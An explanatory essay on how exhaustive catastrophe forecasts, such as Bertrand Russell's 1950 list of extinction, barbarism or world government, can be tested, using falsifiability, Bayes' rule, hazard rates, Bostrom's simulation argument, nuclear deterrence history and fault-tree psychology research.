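# Can catastrophe forecasts that list every outcome be refuted, and how should "if we survive, then" arguments be judged?

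## What did Bertrand Russell predict in 1950, and what happened?

A catastrophe forecast is a prediction that human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or some comparable disaster will happen, or will happen unless people act to stop it. Most forecasters name one danger. A few list several outcomes, most of them terrible, and claim that one of these will occur and nothing else can. Such a prediction is an *exhaustive forecast*. Writers made many of them about nuclear weapons after 1945, and some people now make them about artificial intelligence. They raise problems that weather forecasts don't, partly because some of the listed outcomes would leave nobody around to check.

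Bertrand Russell (1872–1970), the British logician and philosopher, made an unusually clean one. Russell (1950), in *Unpopular Essays*, a collection for general readers, opened the chapter "The Future of Mankind" with a prediction about the next fifty years. Before the end of the century, he wrote, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have come about:

1. the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on Earth;
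2. a return to barbarism, after a catastrophic fall in the world's population;
3. the unification of the world under a single government that holds a monopoly of all the major weapons of war.

Right after listing the three possibilities, Russell wrote that he did not know which would happen, or even which was the most likely. He was sure, however, that the system of separate armed states could not go on.

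Russell did not expect the next world war to kill everyone unless it came late, after another long round of weapons research. In a 1951 book he still expected mankind to survive a third world war, according to *“The Next Half-Century,” pages 136-144* (2013), a chapter summary on the blog Reading Russell. In 1952 he was less certain.

### How he got to three

Russell had worked out most of the argument before the atomic bomb existed. In *Power*, Russell (1938) described the great powers as competing for wealth, for control over beliefs and above all for life itself, since killing is the main way to win. He thought the competition could end only if one international government replaced national armed forces and national sovereignty. Otherwise, a large part of the population of the civilised countries would die, and the rest would sink into "destitution and semi-barbarism". This collapse and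 the single government became the second and third entries of his 1950 list. He added extinction when the atomic bomb appeared. In August 1945, in an essay he was still writing when the news from Nagasaki arrived, he wrote that mankind would either perish or have to acquire a little common sense.

Put together from these writings and from his talks of 1947, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Sovereign states quarrel, and no authority above them is strong enough to settle the quarrel.
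2. Weapons keep getting deadlier, so each great war is worse than the last.
3. Treaties against the worst weapons will not hold once a war has begun.
4. So while several armed powers exist, there will sooner or later be a war between them, with whatever weapons they have by then.
5. That war leaves no survivors, or scattered survivors, or a victor strong enough to disarm everybody else. The one way to avoid it is for governments to set up the single authority first.

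Russell disagreed with most advocates of disarmament on the third step. The Spectator (1947) reported that in a lecture that December he dismissed all resolutions to outlaw the bomb as "futile". He had a higher opinion of the Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for international control and inspection of atomic energy, and granted that inspectors might prevent manufacture in peacetime. But a state at war has every reason to throw the inspectors out and start building. He therefore insisted that the world authority have a monopoly on the major weapons, so that no one else would have the means to start the war.

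The list produced by the fifth step covers the ways in which a world of rival armed states can end. It omits the case in which that world still exists on the last day of the century. Only the fourth step rules this case out, but its "sooner or later" does not mean "before 2001". Suppose the chance of a general nuclear war had been 2 per cent in every year. War would then have been certain in the long run, but there would still have been a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of getting through fifty years without one. To be 95 per cent sure of a war by the deadline, Russell would have needed a yearly chance of nearly 6 per cent, and nothing in the five steps yields such a figure. A newspaper report of a BBC talk in March 1947, *Britain Would Be Battleground in Atom Warfare*, quotes him as allowing "a few years" for a new political and military order before world-wide disaster, whereas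 three years later he allowed half a century.

Russell's belief that his list of outcomes was complete also affected what he was prepared to recommend. In the 1945 essay, he thought that the United States could force international control on the world while it alone had the bomb, and that if this took "one or two wars" they would be short. He doubted that Washington would do it. Failing that, he hoped that a single power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace, and that "if any civilized government survives", orderly progress could begin again. By 1947 he was proposing an alliance of willing nations that would coerce the unwilling, by war if necessary. These proposals are startling given Russell's reputation as a pacifist (he was never a strict one), but they follow easily from the belief that the only alternatives are extinction and barbarism, since a limited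 war seems much less terrible than either. Such a war is much harder to justify if there is a fourth possibility, in which the rival powers simply don't attack each other.

Many others posed the choice similarly. American atomic scientists called their 1946 book of essays *One World or None*, and Einstein (1947) pressed for supranational control of atomic energy in *Atomic War or Peace*. Burnham (1947), whose politics were very different from theirs, wrote in *The Struggle for the World* that the "only two real alternatives" were a communist conquest of the world and a democratic world order led by the United States.

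### What the world looked like in 2000

When the deadline passed on 31 December 2000, about 6.1 billion people were alive, up from 2.5 billion when Russell wrote. There had been no third world war and no general collapse. There was also no world government. The United Nations had 189 member states but no arsenal of its own. The spread of nuclear weapons had moved the world away from Russell's third outcome. Two countries had the bomb in 1950, and eight had it by 2000, counting Israel, which has never admitted it.

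Stefan Schubert, then a researcher at Oxford, posted the opening of the essay on Twitter in February 2021 and called the prediction "quite wrong". That verdict is hard to dispute for the three outcomes. UnHerd (2021), a British comment site, responded to the tweet with ten reasons for the failure, some of them jokes. One was mutually assured destruction, the prospect that any attacker would be destroyed in return. Such nuclear deterrence between rival states is the obvious candidate for what Russell left out. Another was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American attack to be a false alarm. If Petrov is the explanation, Russell was nearly right, which is different from having reasoned badly. A third was that people tend to muddle through, and UnHerd questioned whether this was really "unforeseeable" in 1950.

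Russell prefaced his list with "Unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", which is an *escape clause*, wording that exempts a forecast from some failures. A defender can say that the clause applied, so the forecast stands. A critic can say that continued rivalry between the states was highly foreseeable, since they had always been rivals.

Russell never had to choose between these replies, because he died thirty years before the deadline. He did not regard the years without catastrophe as evidence against him. In *Man's Peril*, a BBC radio talk four years after the essay, he told listeners to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest" (Russell, 1954). In 1961 he restated the choice without a date. In 1967, looking back on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he asked in *The Last Essay*, "Can we count on this always happening?" The philosopher Lackey later reviewed Russell's writings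 on nuclear war and credited him with at least one lasting contribution to nuclear strategy, but also found "serious lacunae".

### Falsifiable and falsified

The philosopher of science Karl Popper distinguished falsifiable claims from falsified ones, which people often confuse. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. This depends only on the claim, so we can check it before there is any evidence. A claim is *falsified* once someone has made an observation that contradicts it.

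Without the escape clause, Russell's list was falsifiable in 1950, because anyone could describe what would refute it. The list would be false if, in January 2001, billions of people lived under separate governments, several with their own nuclear weapons. They did, so the list was also falsified. By contrast, no observation on any date could contradict the claim that there will be a world government one day, because its defenders can always wait longer.

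Popper measured how much a claim tells us by how much it rules out, so a longer list of outcomes makes a prediction safer but less informative. If Russell had added "or things go on roughly as they are", he would have been right, but he would have given his readers little reason to do anything.

With the escape clause restored, the forecast has the form "if nothing quite unforeseeable occurs, then one of these three will". To contradict it, a critic must show that none of the three outcomes occurred and that nothing unforeseeable did either. Anyone can easily check the first condition, but the second requires a judgment about what people in 1950 could have foreseen, and honest readers may disagree about that.

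### Conditional probability

The Japan Times (2016) summarised the essay as saying that Russell saw world government as the only alternative to the other two outcomes. His list therefore also implies a conditional claim that *if* civilisation survives the century, there will be a world government.

The probability of one thing given another, written P(A|B), is a *conditional probability*. To find it, take only the cases in which B happens and ask in what share of them A happens too:

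P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A is "there is a world government by 2000" and B is "civilisation survives to 2000". The table gives invented figures for three imaginary forecasters in 1950. "Anything else" means that civilisation survives without a world government. Each row adds up to 100 per cent.

| Forecaster | Extinction | Barbarism | World government | Anything else | P(world government \| civilisation survives) |
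|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful, closed list | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0% | 90/90 = 100% |
| Gloomy, closed list | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Open list | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30/60 = 50% |

The first two differ on almost everything but give the conditional the same certainty, entirely because both have a zero in the "anything else" column. So Russell could consistently decline to say which outcome was most likely and still be sure that survival required a world government. But his confidence in the conditional was only as justified as his reason for putting a zero, or something close to it, in that column.

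### Bayes' rule

Falsification is all or nothing. Most evidence isn't, and *Bayes' rule* covers the general case. It gives the probability a person should assign to a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses being considered.

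Suppose someone in 1950 gives each of two views a probability of one half. On Russell's view, rival armed states cannot last, and there is a 90 per cent chance that one of his three outcomes happens by 2000. The remaining 10 per cent is for the unforeseeable. On the other view, rival states with nuclear weapons can coexist for a long time, and the chance of one of the three outcomes is only 20 per cent. Then 2000 passes, and none of the three has happened.

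This evidence had a probability of 0.1 on Russell's view and 0.8 on the rival view, so its overall probability was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Russell's view falls from 50 per cent to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11 per cent. The evidence was eight times as probable on the rival view as on Russell's. This ratio is called the *likelihood ratio*, and it alone determines how much the evidence shifts the odds between the two views.

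The final probability depends on how much room Russell's escape clause left for a fourth outcome. If his view ruled one out, the 0.1 becomes 0, and so does the final probability, however strongly anyone believed him beforehand. This is falsification, as a limiting case of Bayes' rule. If his view left a 60 per cent chance of something not on the list, the final probability is 43 per cent, and the quiet end of the century barely counts against him. Russell put no number on "quite unforeseeable", so a reader who wants to know how wrong he was has to choose one, and in 2001 it is tempting to choose a number that gives the answer the reader prefers.

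The calculation also treats survival as ordinary evidence, even though no one would have been alive to do the calculation if the first outcome had happened.

Russell's forecast raises three sets of questions. Can an outcome missing from a supposedly complete list refute the forecast, and why do careful people leave such outcomes out? What does an "if we survive" claim commit anyone to, and what may the survivors conclude? How should anyone judge a forecaster when the warning may have helped prevent the disaster, and when the disaster would have left no one to confirm that the warning was right?

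## Can a forecast that lists every outcome be refuted by one it left out?

It can, provided the forecaster names the outcomes, sets a date and allows no exceptions. "A or B or C will happen by date T" is a single claim, and it is false exactly when T passes and none of the three has happened, whatever the reason. A critic in January 2001 could therefore refute Russell's list without explaining the Cold War or having thought of a fourth possibility in 1950.

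Russell claimed that nothing outside his list could happen, and one counterexample is enough to refute that. He may well have been right that extinction and collapse were real dangers, but that doesn't make his forecast right. "Nuclear war could destroy civilisation" is a separate claim about what could happen, and the quiet end of the century doesn't contradict it.

Adding outcomes to a forecast makes it more likely to come true, but the forecast then rules out less. Suppose a forecaster in 1950 gives extinction a 10 per cent chance, barbarism 15 per cent and world government 20 per cent. No two of these can hold at the same time, so their probabilities can be added. A forecast of extinction alone has a 10 per cent chance of coming true, "extinction or barbarism" has 25 per cent, and the full list has 45 per cent. The total probability of the outcomes ruled out falls from 90 per cent to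 75 and then 55.

Russell may have made a much riskier forecast in the same year. The Spectator (1950) discussed a cabled report of a speech in Sydney, though it suspected that the report distorted what he said. According to the cable, he believed that the first stages of a third world war had already begun. The war proper would probably last ten years, and Londoners would probably not survive it, though America, South Africa and Australia would. The magazine gave his ten-year estimate about as much weight as one from the comedian Danny Kaye. If Russell did say this, his critics could check whether the war came, how long it lasted and who survived. By 1960 the forecast would have looked very bad, while the list in the essay still had forty years to run.

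At the other extreme, a forecaster can add a *catch-all*, "or something else", which makes the forecast true whatever happens. Every possible observation then has the same probability whether or not the forecaster understands the world, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and we learn nothing from the result. If the forecaster instead gives the catch-all a probability, as in "90 per cent for these three, 10 per cent for anything else", no single outcome can falsify the forecast. But a century in which none of the three happens counts heavily against it, as the Bayes calculation for Russell's view showed.

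### Escape clauses

Russell's "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" works as a catch-all on one reading and not on another.

The emptiest reading is "unless I am wrong", which treats any failure of the list as proof that something unforeseeable occurred. A slightly better reading is "unless something occurs that I did not foresee". This at least depends on what Russell foresaw, but it would make a forecaster harder to refute the fewer possibilities he had considered.

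The reading worth defending is "unless an event occurs that no informed person in 1950 could have foreseen". It is also the closest to his words, since "quite unforeseeable" is much stronger than "unforeseen". Historians could check this reading by identifying what prevented the listed outcomes and then searching what informed people wrote before the essay came out. A single dated document describing the actual outcome would greatly weaken the excuse that it was unforeseeable.

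Several of the explanations that UnHerd offered fail this test because they cover too little of the half-century. The collapse of Soviet communism may have been unforeseeable in 1950, but the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991, so its end can't explain the four decades of peace between the superpowers before that, and Petrov's judgment explains only one night. UnHerd also suggested that most countries found a nuclear arsenal too much bother, and that bombing one's export markets is bad for business. Neither suggestion explains much about the United States and the Soviet Union, which had both built arsenals and traded little with each other. Deterrence covers the whole period, so the excuse depends mostly on whether informed people could have foreseen deterrence in 1950.

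The word "occurs" also makes the clause awkward to invoke. The clause exempts Russell if something happens, but the main fact about the following fifty years is that the rivalry went on without the war. Anyone who invokes the clause has to find an event that explains why the war didn't happen, and "the same situation continued" is hardly an event.

### Vague entries

A defender can also rescue a failed list by interpreting one of its entries more loosely. Some people say Russell's third outcome partly came about, because the United Nations exists and trade now links the major powers.

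The UN is not a world government in Russell's sense, because it has never had a monopoly of the major weapons. A looser definition that included bodies like the UN would make his forecast pointless. The UN was founded in 1945, five years before his essay, so one of his three outcomes would already have happened and the forecast would have been true when he published it.

Eleven years later, Russell (1961) made the definition even stricter in *Has Man a Future?*, a short paperback on the nuclear danger. He observed that people could quite easily set up an organisation called a World Government that didn't prevent war. He refused to "dignify" an organisation with that name unless it commanded all serious armed force. States would keep only enough force for internal policing. The world authority would recruit in every country, make its own weapons and inspect everybody else. Its larger units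 would have to mix nationalities, because national contingents might obey their own governments in a crisis. UN peacekeeping forces consist of national contingents on loan, the arrangement he was warning against.

Russell's own entries later became vaguer. In his 1967 manuscript, *The Last Essay*, the choice is between "nothingness and conciliation", and humanity must make it repeatedly "until the sun grows cold". Conciliation has no threshold. A treaty would count, and so might a telephone line between Moscow and Washington, or one leader's decision to back down. If people are still alive, someone can always find an act of conciliation that explains it. The word describes the second half of the twentieth century far better than "world government" does. But to turn it into a forecast, Russell would have had to say in advance what does *not* count as conciliation, such as two rivals avoiding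 war while adding to their arsenals.

### Missing deadlines

Russell also dropped the date in the 1961 book. In its sixth chapter, he asked what conditions people must meet if they are to go on existing "for a long time". He saw no physical reason why human life shouldn't last for many millions of years, so the danger came from man himself. He then narrowed the question to "scientific man", meaning people who still possess modern technology, and said he was looking beyond the next ten or even hundred years. He thought scientific man might get through periods of great danger "by means of expedients and by the help of luck", but that the luck would not last. He thought it "practically certain" that scientific man would not "long survive" while separate states kept their own armed forces, and he considered a single authority with irresistible power indispensable.

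Russell's list of outcomes had changed as well. He had once thought that the victor in a nuclear war might unite the world, but he considered this impossible now that both sides had the hydrogen bomb. Only neutral countries could still gain a world empire. If China stayed neutral and the wind blew from the east during the few days of the war, China might gain it; if the wind blew from the west, South Africa and Australia might. He thought this improbable, since the war would most likely ruin the neutral countries too. He also no longer treated barbarism as a final state. Survivors without institutions might repeat the last hundred thousand years of history, regain our present level of wisdom and destroy themselves again.

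Sixty-five years of survival don't contradict Russell's 1961 forecast, because he had set aside even a century as too short a test. Measured against millions of years, "not long" could mean a thousand. The claim isn't completely empty, since it would be absurd to go on defending it after a hundred thousand years of peaceful coexistence between nuclear powers. But no critic will live to see the point at which defending it becomes absurd, and the book doesn't indicate when that would be.

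Still, the later version is better argued. In 1961 he replaced a claim that anyone could check with one that his premises came closer to supporting.

"Sooner or later" becomes much clearer with a number attached. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If the rate is h per year and stays the same, the earlier sum for a 2 per cent yearly chance of war generalises to

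P(catastrophe within n years) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

| Hazard rate per year | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Time until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 693 years |
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 69 years |
| 5% | 92.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 14 years |

Every row makes catastrophe certain in the end. Three people who each hold one of these rates can therefore all agree with Russell's 1961 sentence, even though the first expects catastrophe to come after her grandchildren's lifetimes and the third expects it before she has any grandchildren. Russell's 1950 forecast distinguishes between the rates because it has a deadline. It was a reasonable bet at 5 per cent a year, but at 1 per cent it was more likely to be wrong than right. Fifty years without catastrophe are also about eight times as probable at 1 per cent as at 5 per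 cent, though survivors have a special difficulty in using that ratio, because nobody could have observed the alternative.

The catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't fall too fast. Suppose the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, to 4.5 per cent, then 4.05 per cent. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is then about 60 per cent. So a forecaster who writes "sooner or later" has assumed something about every future year, and needs a reason for it. Russell's reason was that war would grow more and more deadly as long as scientific technique persisted. That is a reason to expect worse wars, but not obviously equally frequent ones, since leaders may start fewer wars when they are more afraid of them.

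### Lists that follow from premises

A forecaster can list every outcome that comes to mind, but then the only reason to think the list is complete is that nobody has thought of anything else. The forecaster can also derive the list from premises, in which case it is complete if the premises are true and the steps are valid.

The best-known list of this second kind is the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. It isn't a forecast with a date, and one of its outcomes concerns the present, but its structure is unusually explicit. It has two technical terms. A *posthuman* civilisation is one that has developed the technologies we can already see to be physically possible, above all very powerful computers. An *ancestor simulation* is a computer simulation that such a civilisation runs of its own past, with the brains of the people in it simulated finely enough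 to be conscious. Bostrom's conclusion is that at least one of these is true:

1. the human species will very probably go extinct before it becomes posthuman;
2. almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running many ancestor simulations;
3. we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The list comes from a fraction. Let p be the share of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that stage. The share of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then

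f = (p × N × H) / (p × N × H + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

N is the share of posthuman civilisations interested in running simulations, multiplied by the number of simulations each interested one runs. Bostrom thought the second number would be extremely large. He estimated that a mature civilisation using one planet's resources could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a second, with less than a millionth of its computing power.

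If each interested civilisation runs a modest one million simulations, a tenth of civilisations mature, and a tenth of those are interested, then pN is 10,000 and f is 99.99 per cent. For f to fall below one half, the product of the two shares must be less than one in a million, so at least one share must be below one in a thousand. Therefore either almost no civilisations mature, or almost none that mature are interested, or nearly everyone like us is simulated. The last step is to infer that if nearly everyone like us is simulated, we almost certainly are too.

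In a reply to a critic, Bostrom (2009) stressed that the simulation argument is meant to show only that at least one of its three propositions is true, "given some plausible assumptions". The objection that civilisations might mature and run millions of simulations while we live outside all of them therefore fails unless the objector says which assumption is wrong.

Critics have found several outcomes that Bostrom's list may have left out. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) makes the assumptions easier to see by listing five propositions that together entail that you are probably simulated. Two of them, that many advanced civilisations don't destroy themselves and that many want to run simulations, are roughly the denials of Bostrom's first two outcomes. The other three are that conscious minds can be simulated, that technological progress won't stop any time soon, and that if simulated beings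 greatly outnumber the rest, you are probably one of them. If any of these three is false, there is a possible future that Bostrom's list left out.

The one about progress resembles a problem in Russell's forecast. In the formula, p is small if few civilisations become posthuman *for whatever reason*, but the first outcome on the list covers only extinction. A species that survives indefinitely without developing the technology therefore fits the formula but not the list. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) touch on this in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, where they remark that 100 million years should be ample time for a species like ours either to die out or to become posthuman. That is plausible, but it is a premise about how long things can go on as they are, and Russell's list failed because of a premise of the same kind.

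Whether a simulated mind would be conscious is more actively disputed. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a perfect simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated kidney does not filter blood. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that if some physical structure matters for consciousness, the objector should specify it, and the simulation will then have to include it. The reply is fair, but it only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom's list needs the positive claim that some simulations would contain conscious people. If none would, posthuman civilisations could run millions of simulations with nobody living in them.

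*Algorithmic idealism* concedes that a traditional physicalist will find it difficult to deny the step from headcounts to probabilities. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) rejects that step, holding that the number of copies of a person's state does not by itself determine what that person should expect to experience next. This argument depends on an unusual theory in which first-person states are fundamental and their place in an external world is secondary, so it will persuade few people who don't already accept the theory.

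The most instructive objection came from Bostrom himself, who found with the mathematician Kulczycki that the original formula was wrong and that all three propositions could be false together. In an example modelled on theirs, with invented figures, nine civilisations become posthuman after a billion people have lived in each, and each runs 1,000 simulations of its history. A tenth civilisation never becomes posthuman but lasts so long that 1,000 trillion people live in it. Ninety per cent of the civilisations become posthuman and all of those run simulations, so the first two propositions are false. The formula puts the simulated share of people at 99.9 per cent. But there are 9 trillion simulated people and slightly more than 1,000 trillion real ones, so the true share is under 1 per cent and the third proposition is false too.

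The mistake was to use one average, H, for both kinds of civilisation, which lets it cancel out. Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs. The first assumes that civilisations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger populations before the posthuman stage than those that do. The argument still holds if their populations are up to a million times larger. If the simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people before that stage, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail.

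The second repair counts only people at a particular point in history. It ranks the people in each history by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor to run at one megahertz. Each history, simulated or real, contains at most one person ranked one billionth, however long it lasts. A person with that rank can therefore compare numbers of histories instead of numbers of people, so the enormous population of the tenth civilisation no longer affects the result.

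Philosophers discussed the argument for eight years before anyone pointed out its error in print, so deriving a list from premises does not guarantee that the list is complete. But once someone found the gap, philosophers could identify exactly which step had produced it and what further assumption would close it.

Other critics accept the list and argue over which outcome is true. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom once put the chance that we are simulated at about 20 per cent, and that the philosopher David Chalmers later said roughly 25 per cent. Harris thinks these estimates are too high, because running simulations is dangerous for anyone who might be simulated. Simulated people could run simulations of their own, and every layer draws on the same finite computers at the bottom. Eventually a new layer overloads those computers, or people lower down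 notice the threat and switch the simulation off, and everyone in the layers above disappears. A civilisation that can't rule out being simulated therefore has a selfish reason to abstain, which supports the second outcome. But that outcome requires almost every mature civilisation to abstain. If a tenth of civilisations mature and only one in every thousand of those runs a million simulations, 99 per cent of people would still be simulated.

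Russell's list also rested on premises, so when it failed in 2000, either at least one premise was false or the premises did not entail the list. Logic alone doesn't determine which part a defender should give up. Russell could have abandoned the claim that treaties fail in wartime or the claim that rival armed states must eventually fight, but he would have lost his case for world government either way. In 1961 he had already given up the date, the concession that weakened his argument least.

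## Why do lists of possible futures miss outcomes?

Russell's list omitted a world in which rival nuclear-armed states deter each other from using their weapons. This *mutual deterrence* is most stable when both sides have a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of each side's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Then neither side gains by striking first or has to launch quickly for fear of losing its arsenal.

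Lackey found no analysis of this even in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), which he thinks condenses all of Russell's ideas on the subject from the late 1950s. Russell did know by then that nobody could win a nuclear war. He compared the standoff to Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. He argued that statesmen might play it a few times without an accident, but sooner or later neither would be able to bear the other's jeers. Lackey credits this comparison as Russell's lasting contribution, since game theorists studied the game for decades afterwards.

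Chicken is a harsher game than Russell realised. Each driver does best by holding firm while the other swerves, so bullying works best against a driver known for good sense. Russell's appeals to the common interest in survival don't solve that problem. But the game fits the open threats of the 1950s much better than what came later. In Lackey's account, much of the danger, including the advantage of striking first, disappeared once both sides had a second-strike capability in the late 1960s. Shipyards were already building the submarines that would contribute most to that capability in the year Russell's book came out.

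Russell overlooked deterrence too when he proposed, in the late 1940s, threatening the Soviet Union with war, and he assumed that the United States would win quickly. Lackey points out that the United States had thirteen atomic bombs in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission. Lackey thinks such a war would have ended with a massacre in Russia and the Red Army in control of western Europe. By Lackey's account, Russell had in 1945 considered that outcome worse than atomic war. The size of the stockpile was secret, but Russell could have recognized that he didn't know it.

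### Could anyone in 1950 have foreseen deterrence?

Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, had described nuclear deterrence by September 1945, in a memorandum for a conference on atomic energy held there six weeks after Hiroshima. Only the United States had the bomb, but Viner expected other countries to catch up. He reasoned that each side could then answer an attack in kind, which made the bomb "a war deterrent, a peace-making force". According to a 1983 lecture published in The New York Review of Books, this was the first use of the word "deterrent" in connection with the bomb.

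Bernard Brodie, a naval historian and former student of Viner's, attended the same conference and worked the idea out in detail. His *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) began from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that atomic bombs are weapons for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state that expected to lose its own cities would not think victory worth the loss, even if victory were guaranteed. A good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, must now exist mainly to avert them.

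Brodie did not think the bomb made war impossible. He worried about reckless rulers, about one country secretly building bombs under an international ban, and about generals who failed to adapt. But he had little patience with campaigners for world government who argued on an "or else" basis and never asked whether their proposal was feasible. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, quotes another passage in which Brodie complains that most public commentators equated war with obliteration. He preferred to examine "the various possibilities inherent in the situation" before taking any of them for granted. Russell's essay, four years later, has the fault Brodie complained about.

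This idea was not obscure. Brodie's chapter appeared in Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), *The Absolute Weapon*, and a surviving copy of the February draft is marked "Property of General D.D. Eisenhower". Eisenhower was then chief of staff of the US Army.

If Russell's escape clause covers only what no informed person could have foreseen, it doesn't cover deterrence. A narrower defence is that neither Viner nor Brodie predicted that deterrence would hold until 2000, and that its stable form depended on machines nobody had yet built. In 1946 Brodie thought that a guided rocket with a range of thousands of miles was still very much in the future. But Russell could have listed deterrence as a possible outcome without believing that it would last or knowing how it could.

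Deterrence may also be the wrong explanation, or only part of the right one. The near misses suggest that luck mattered, though the world needed less of it if deterrence kept the yearly risk of war low. Politics changed too. Brodie had warned that the bomb might deter a direct attack without preventing the crises that lead to war, so leaders still had to manage those crises. Lackey thinks calmer heads prevailed after Cuba.

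Slow proliferation probably also helped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Eight nuclear states form 28 pairs that could fight each other, while twenty would form 190. Most of those pairs would have had no quarrel, but some would have, and new arsenals are often small and vulnerable to a first strike.

Russell's list omitted the outcome that occurred, which was several armed states and no general war. Historians may disagree about why it occurred, but that does little to defend the list, because someone in 1950 could have thought of this outcome without knowing any of their explanations. Even by luck alone, a country can run a risk for fifty years without disaster.

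### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper offered a more general reason why nobody can list every future. His argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is closer to a point of logic than to pessimism about forecasters. Anyone who can predict the full content of a discovery already knows that content, so it is no longer a future discovery. For example, someone who could have written down in 1900 exactly what physicists would know about nuclear fission in 1940 would have known it in 1900.

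Popper's argument applies to developments that new knowledge might influence. He did not conclude that all social prediction is impossible, and an economist can still predict that a certain shortage will raise a certain price. The argument is also stronger against detailed predictions than against coarse ones. Nobody in 1900 could have described a hydrogen bomb, but a list of humanity's possible futures with only two entries, "extinct by 2000" and "not extinct by 2000", would have been complete.

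It also fails to explain Russell's mistake, because he was good at predicting weapons. Lackey notes that Russell, speaking in the House of Lords in November 1945, expected cheaper and more destructive atomic bombs, a fusion bomb somewhat later, and a Soviet bomb within a few years. General Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected no Soviet bomb before 1965. Russell could predict these developments because the basic science already existed. Viner's argument about deterrence required even less technical knowledge, since it started from the fact that one bomb can destroy a city.

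Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a case that fits Popper better. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on the reliability of risk estimates, discusses it. Kelvin, a nineteenth-century physicist, used the Earth's temperature and conduction of heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody knew that radioactivity existed. More careful thought would not have added it to his list, whereas Russell could have added deterrence to his by thinking more carefully or reading existing work.

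### What people do with an incomplete list

Psychologists have studied the avoidable kind of omission with *fault trees*, diagrams that group the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

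One group of students saw this full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they saw. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

*Facts vs. Fears*, a later chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), gives the main figures. Students with the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". For students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, that share should have risen to 46.8 per cent to cover what had been cut, but it only doubled. These students assigned an extra 30 or so of every 100 failures to the battery, the fuel system and the rest of the engine, because those were the branches they could see. In a second study, people with a shortened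 tree also judged starting failure itself to be less likely.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Expertise seems to help somewhat, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than those who knew less, but still didn't move enough probability to the catch-all.

The effect has several possible explanations. People may not easily think of the missing causes. They may think of them but put them in the wrong category, so that an ignition fault ends up in "other engine problems". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations experimentally and found that difficulty thinking of the missing causes was a broad problem, and that confusion about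 categories sometimes added to it.

Russell may have had the same difficulty. In 1950 most adults could remember a world war, many could remember two, and nobody could remember a long peace between nuclear powers. That experience may have made him too ready to expect another disaster. Slovic and colleagues cite an example of the opposite error, from a study in which people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood in their recent experience as the worst that could happen.

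### When more detail makes the estimate worse

The obvious remedy is to describe the missing possibilities one by one, which psychologists call *unpacking*. This helps when someone has left branches out, but it can also raise the probability people assign to a branch that was already listed. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch of the car tree in two, people judged its causes more important in total, though they had learned nothing new about cars.

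Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put both effects into one account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a *support*, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

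P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is a broad description that covers A1 and A2, which can't both happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

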